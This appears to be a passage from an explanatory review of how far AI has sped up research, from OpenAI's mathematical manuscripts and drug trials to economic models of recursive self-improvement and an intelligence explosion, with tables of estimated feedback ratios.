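Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and news reports in late November still gave that figure. Outside checks of the rest are patchy. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven relevant and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores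 y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A correct proof may not be new, either. After OpenAI announced ten other results in August, one mathematician complained to Scientific American that a key argument in one of them had first appeared in his 2016 paper. Lean can't check whether an argument is new, so people who know the literature have to.

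Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solving problems is only part of mathematics, and that finding the right question is often harder. Machines may be starting to find questions too. Some of the questions the manuscripts answer were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. Even if the model did pose these questions, they may not all be important, and mathematicians may need years to decide which are.

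The release is strong evidence that machines can produce research-level mathematics much faster than people can absorb it. It is weaker evidence of how much machines have discovered, because more than half of the main results have not been checked by software.

### Research with slower feedback

Machines have done less well where a computer can't check the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

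Two cases can't establish a success rate. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submitted papers, so two rejections would not be unusual for human researchers either. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Still, they knew the problems better than any referee would, and the result fits METR's finding that agents are weakest where success is hard to define.

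In biology, it can also be hard to tell who discovered what. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. These accounts could both be true, since "helped" can mean anything from suggesting the central idea to refining someone else's. Without a full record of what the researchers told Claude, outsiders can't measure what it contributed, and they can learn little from the case about whether it could have made the discovery alone.

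Drug trials give a clearer comparison. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how molecules discovered with AI had done in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The numbers are small, and the molecules date from before today's models. But the pattern makes sense, because chemists have plenty of data on what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, so a program can learn it. Doctors often find out only from the trial whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease.

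### Has science as a whole sped up?

The evidence so far shows mainly that researchers who use AI produce more, though science as a whole should eventually move faster if AI helps them. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026), in *Nature*, studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work cited one another less.

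The threefold difference probably overstates what AI does for a scientist, because people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway. The narrowing is small, and Hao and colleagues attribute it to AI's need for data, which draws researchers to questions where data are already plentiful. Most of the papers also predate the current models, and "AI" in them often means a program that classifies images or predicts a chemical property. An agent that can plan a study might widen the range of topics or narrow it further.

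Software shows a similar gap between effort and output, with more recent tools. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures apply to the same programmers, each release now involves about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for it. The download figures are harder to interpret, because users have limited time and might download no more programs even if the programs had become much better.

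The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that this gap between production and progress could widen until AI does more harm than good. They compare AI to extra lanes on a highway where the delay is at the toll booth. In science the delay comes from researchers' limited attention, which Chu and Evans identified as a bottleneck in large fields, and more papers would only lengthen the queue. AI also makes it easier to publish mistakes. By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common.

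Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is about understanding. They worry that AI will let scientists keep improving the predictions of a flawed theory when they need to replace it. Ptolemy's followers, for example, kept their Earth-centred model accurate by adding more loops to the planets' paths, and better predictions alone would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre.

There are good replies to each argument, but none removes the problem:

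- **Attention.** Programs can read too, and could point researchers to the few papers that matter. But OpenAI's manuscripts show how the toll booth works in practice. One mathematician told The Verge that merely going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming.
- **Errors.** AI can also find mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and they mention projects that already use it to check papers. In mathematics Lean can keep false proofs out altogether. Most sciences have nothing comparable.
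- **Understanding.** A prediction can be valuable without a theory. Biologists use predicted protein structures to design experiments even though the program doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. For a patient who needs a drug, that may be enough, but it is a poor substitute if the aim is to learn what the laws of nature are.

Their evidence that science has slowed is also weaker now, because it includes a fall in disruptiveness that has largely disappeared after corrections. They acknowledged at the time that every such measure has flaws, and that progress has clearly slowed relative to effort but it is less clear that it has slowed overall. But their argument about AI requires only that progress be limited by something other than producing papers, not that it has already slowed.

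Mathematics is the field most likely to have sped up. A quarter of Bloom's 68 problems were solved within about two months, after mathematicians had failed for decades to solve most of them. Nobody has yet shown a similar jump in the experimental sciences.

### Where machines have the widest lead

The table puts these cases in rough order of how quickly and exactly someone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

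| Work | How people find out whether it succeeded | Machines compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules decide, within minutes or hours | Expected score of about 99% against the best player |
| Go | The same | Fine Art won after giving the top player two stones |
| Open mathematics | Lean, in hours or days, once someone has formalised the proof | Machines solve some problems that defeated people and fail at others that people solve |
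| Research on AI | Experts judge the paper | The original authors rejected both results |
| New drugs | Clinical trials, over years | No clear advantage in the trials that test whether a drug works |

The machines' lead over human experts shrinks as feedback gets slower and vaguer. When feedback is fast and exact, developers can train a machine on millions of attempts, and the machine can then discard its own failures while it works. In the first three rows, the machines also had the advantage that someone had already stated the goal.

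But even with fast feedback, machines can't outperform people by much if people are already close to the best possible result. Weather programs, for example, get exact feedback every day, but chaos limits how far ahead they can forecast. In chess, the strongest programs may already have made most of the possible improvement over human play.

The pattern may partly reflect what developers have chosen to work on. They chose games and mathematics because success was easy to score, and have put far less effort into teaching machines to judge whether a research question is worth asking. The order of the rows could also change. Checking a difficult proof could take years before mathematicians had Lean, which lets a computer do it overnight. Automated laboratories could similarly shorten some experiments, though not drug trials.

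## Growth models: machine research against rising difficulty

AI research, unlike drug trials, can make machines smarter. A machine that does this research well may build a better machine, which then does it better still. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out whether this feedback can outpace the rising difficulty of discovery.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the 1965 passage in which Good introduced the idea. The argument runs roughly as follows:

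1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't say how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

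The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will build human-level AI within centuries, machines above human level within decades after that, and soon afterwards machines as far above the smartest person as that person is above a mouse. The last step depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis is false in the example above.

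Chalmers also distinguished an explosion in intelligence from one in speed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest adding competition as a third mechanism, because developers keep going to gain the advantage of being first.

### Linear progress from exponential effort

The AI researcher François Chollet replied to such arguments in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. The number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, yet he thinks science has advanced at a roughly linear pace. He expects self-improving AI to advance at a roughly linear pace too.

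One reply is that scientists' tools have improved but their brains have not, and each new scientist still needs decades of schooling. If the researchers were AIs, better software would improve the researchers themselves and let more of them run on the same chips.

Chollet's argument that linear progress takes exponential effort also doesn't settle whether progress will slow down or speed up, because it doesn't cover how fast machines could supply that effort. Suppose each step in ability takes ten times as much research effort as the step before. If each step also makes machines ten times as productive at research, the steps keep coming at the same pace. If it makes them only twice as productive, progress slows, and if it makes them twenty times as productive, progress speeds up.

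In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad made a fuller case against sustained acceleration in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that any process eventually meets a bottleneck, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess. He concluded that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that the evidence for it is not strong enough. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

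The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad's point about ideas is stronger, but an explosion is still possible if machine research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

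### When self-improvement speeds up

The idea production function makes this comparison exact:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose that machines do all the research on AI and that A is the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. Research effort S then grows in step with A, so we can replace S with a multiple of A:

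growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. At r = 2, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

If λ is 1 in the equation, then β equals 1/r, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

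| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.6 million years |

If r is 2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in the six weeks after the tenth. No real process does that, so the equation must stop being accurate before those six weeks end.

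The first and last rows use the values of r for computer chips and the American economy. Research productivity fell steeply in both, but only the economy's value makes self-improvement slow down, so falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

The choice of unit matters less here than it did for chips and crops, because A must be measured so that research effort is proportional to it. For example, if running twice as many researchers took eight times as many transistors, r for chips would drop from 5 to 1.7, still above 1.

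### Estimates for AI software

When a technology improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must be just offsetting growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the work AI software gets out of a given amount of computing has been doubling about 1.33 times a year. The staff of leading AI companies has been doubling about 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.33/1.24, or about 1.07.

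Other researchers have made estimates for different areas of software, which Tadepalli collects. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several areas, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied image recognition, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both image recognition and language models.

| Study | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
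|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. A Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the work by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed to date and the evidence as inconclusive. The newer estimates leave the evidence largely inconclusive.

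Nobody knows how fast AI software is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency, from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. Dividing these by the same growth in staff gives values of r from 0.5 to 2.7, so the choice of efficiency estimate alone can determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

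Estimates of r may be too high in some respects and too low in others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers found their improvements while computing power was growing rapidly. Some of those improvements help only in large models, so r would probably be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, and counting them would raise r. Their coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

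Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if machines did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, AI would advance ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Duplicated work should make the gain less than double. The next table keeps r at their value of about 1.4 and changes only λ.

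| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |

So r determines whether progress speeds up, and r and λ together determine how quickly. The last column shows how much room for improvement the software must still have. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. There is therefore a precedent for a gain of several hundredfold, although the stock of chips was also growing in that case, but none for a gain of 15 million-fold.

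### Computing power for experiments

OpenAI's chips can already produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. An AI model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a day. Chan and colleagues conclude that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's models and the company uses all of this capacity for research.

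If only the number of researchers mattered, replacing 4,000 people with 20 million equally able machines would speed up progress 5,000-fold at a λ of 1, and 70-fold at a λ of one half. This jump would come before the machines had improved anything, and the year-and-a-half calculation leaves it out. The main reason to doubt it is that machine researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

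Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out the consequences in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The answer depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments:

- **It is a good substitute.** The test is still whether r exceeds 1.
- **It is a partial substitute.** If computing power accounts for half of research output, r has to exceed 2.
- **It is a poor substitute.** Extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. An explosion then requires a β below zero, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from machines.

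None of the central estimates of r in the table above reaches 2, so even partial dependence on experiments could prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also looked for the answer in data from AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help much, because it would make the experiments and the training runs cheaper by the same factor, and developers would use the savings to train larger models. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If they get better at this, they may not need large experiments.

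An experiment by an AI company could settle this better than historical data can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They note that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper survey in which managers estimate what they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Tasks that only people can do

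The derivation of r also assumes that machines do all the research. Suppose instead that machines do nine-tenths of it instantly and at no cost, while people must do the rest. If all the researchers move to the remaining tenth, research becomes ten times as fast and then stops speeding up, however good the machines get at their part.

That is the worst case, in which no amount of one kind of work can replace any of another. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution. For example, a team with few people who can judge which test is best can run more tests instead. Under his central assumption, the limit in this example would be about 370-fold rather than tenfold. Because there is still a limit, an explosion also requires the share of work that only people can do to keep shrinking fast enough.

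Tadepalli therefore needs a second ratio, for the speed of automation, to be above 1. He estimates it from METR's time horizons and how long people take to complete METR's tasks. If research work has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets machines take over about 60% of the work still left to people. His estimate of the ratio is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he draws all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios are above 1 in 49% of the draws.

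He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and adding those constraints would lower the figure. In the model, a machine can also do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. In practice, machines fail at some short tasks where success is hard to check, such as judging whether a result is interesting. If such tasks stay with people, the human share will shrink more slowly than it does in the model.

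Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. This doesn't affect the second ratio, which depends on how fast horizons grow, not on their length. But if he is also right that the gap is widening, the ratio is too high.

Machines may also speed up only one part of building AI. Suppose two steps each take half of the computing used to build a model, and machines make one of them 1,000 times as efficient. The total computing falls by just under half, so the whole process is only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the step that has not improved limits it. They also note that some parts have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

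A feedback loop that includes hardware is harder to stop in this way. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that fast enough automation of both software and chip research could in principle cause an explosion even if people still had to do some of the work. But new chips require factories, which take years to build.

### How short a research cycle can get

Even machines that need no help from people have to wait for training runs, some of which last three months or more. Ord calls this delay the generation time and centres his analysis on it. He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, speed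 would become infinite after four years.

Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months. The first three doublings still take three and a half years in total, but every later one takes three months. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, so the minimum cycle time still allows extremely rapid progress, although it prevents speed from ever becoming infinite.

Ord shows that this holds in general. If improvements arrive in separate steps and each step takes at least some fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity in finite time. He expects growth to start at today's exponential rate, speed up as machines shorten the cycle, settle into a faster exponential when the cycle can get no shorter, and finally level off.

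It is uncertain how short the cycle can get. Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one, and more efficient training takes less time. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times so that outsiders can see whether the cycle is shrinking.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI could greatly speed up discovery even without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, people would have tested the first atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission.

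They argue that total research effort will start to grow much faster once machines do about as much research as people. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. The growth can come from more chips and more spending, so r doesn't have to exceed 1.

We can test this with the idea production function and a pessimistic assumption about difficulty. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, a century of progress raises it about 4.4-fold. At the American economy's β of 3.4, each researcher would then add about 1/160 as much to growth as at the start. If technology grew ten times as fast as now, that century of progress would fit into a decade, but keeping up that pace would take about 1,600 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. With heavy duplication (a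 λ of one half), it would take about 2.5 million times today's effort.

Machines could supply that many researchers if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year throughout the decade. At that rate, the number of running copies of an AI system could grow 18-fold in about 15 months, whereas the chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort that much. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, which would leave fewer copies.

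The argument is weaker for fields that depend on slow experiments, which more researchers can't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect some fields to speed up much more than others. The calculation for the whole economy assumes that machine researchers can replace people and experiments in every field, so it shows only that rising difficulty alone would not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

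### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. They assume that AI software efficiency and research effort are each roughly tripling every year, which makes r about 1. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain would have to double research output, so each point would have to raise output by at least 15%.

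Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. Over 4.5 points, that increases research output by about half, but the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much output. On these figures, AI progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

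The 9% figure is rough, partly because it relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. In one METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much research they completed.

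Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude carries out with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. Tadepalli couldn't use the index in his estimates because Anthropic published only the totals.

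If people still had to do the other 74% of the work at their old speed, taking 26% off their hands would let them get through at most 35% more. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the full effect is probably larger. If the share reached 90%, the same calculation would give a tenfold speedup, and each further percentage point would increase the speedup by more than the last.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show that progress can sustain itself either. If AI doubled research effort once and then got no better at research, the pace would double and then slow as the remaining problems got harder. A pace that kept rising after a company stopped adding staff and computing power would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, but no company has stopped adding either for long enough to show this.

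Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders need those figures to estimate r.

### How fast and how far

Progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that happens.

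An explosion could be fast and still end at a modest level. Suppose two technologies each take a year to double in efficiency for the first time. The first has an r of 2 but can never exceed 100 times its current efficiency. The second has an r of 0.8 and much more room to improve. The first explodes and reaches its ceiling after about three years. The second's growth keeps slowing, but it reaches the same level after 11 years and ten times that level after 24.

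Ord lists several limits at which AI could level off, including those of today's kind of chip, neural networks, the available training data, and the system that started the intelligence explosion. Any of these could stop the explosion far below the limits of intelligence. Explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels.

Most of these models also measure efficiency rather than intelligence. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but not necessarily better ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The models may therefore underestimate what machines could do if AI research also made each AI researcher more intelligent.

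They may also overestimate it. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make systems like today's good at work that nobody can score automatically.
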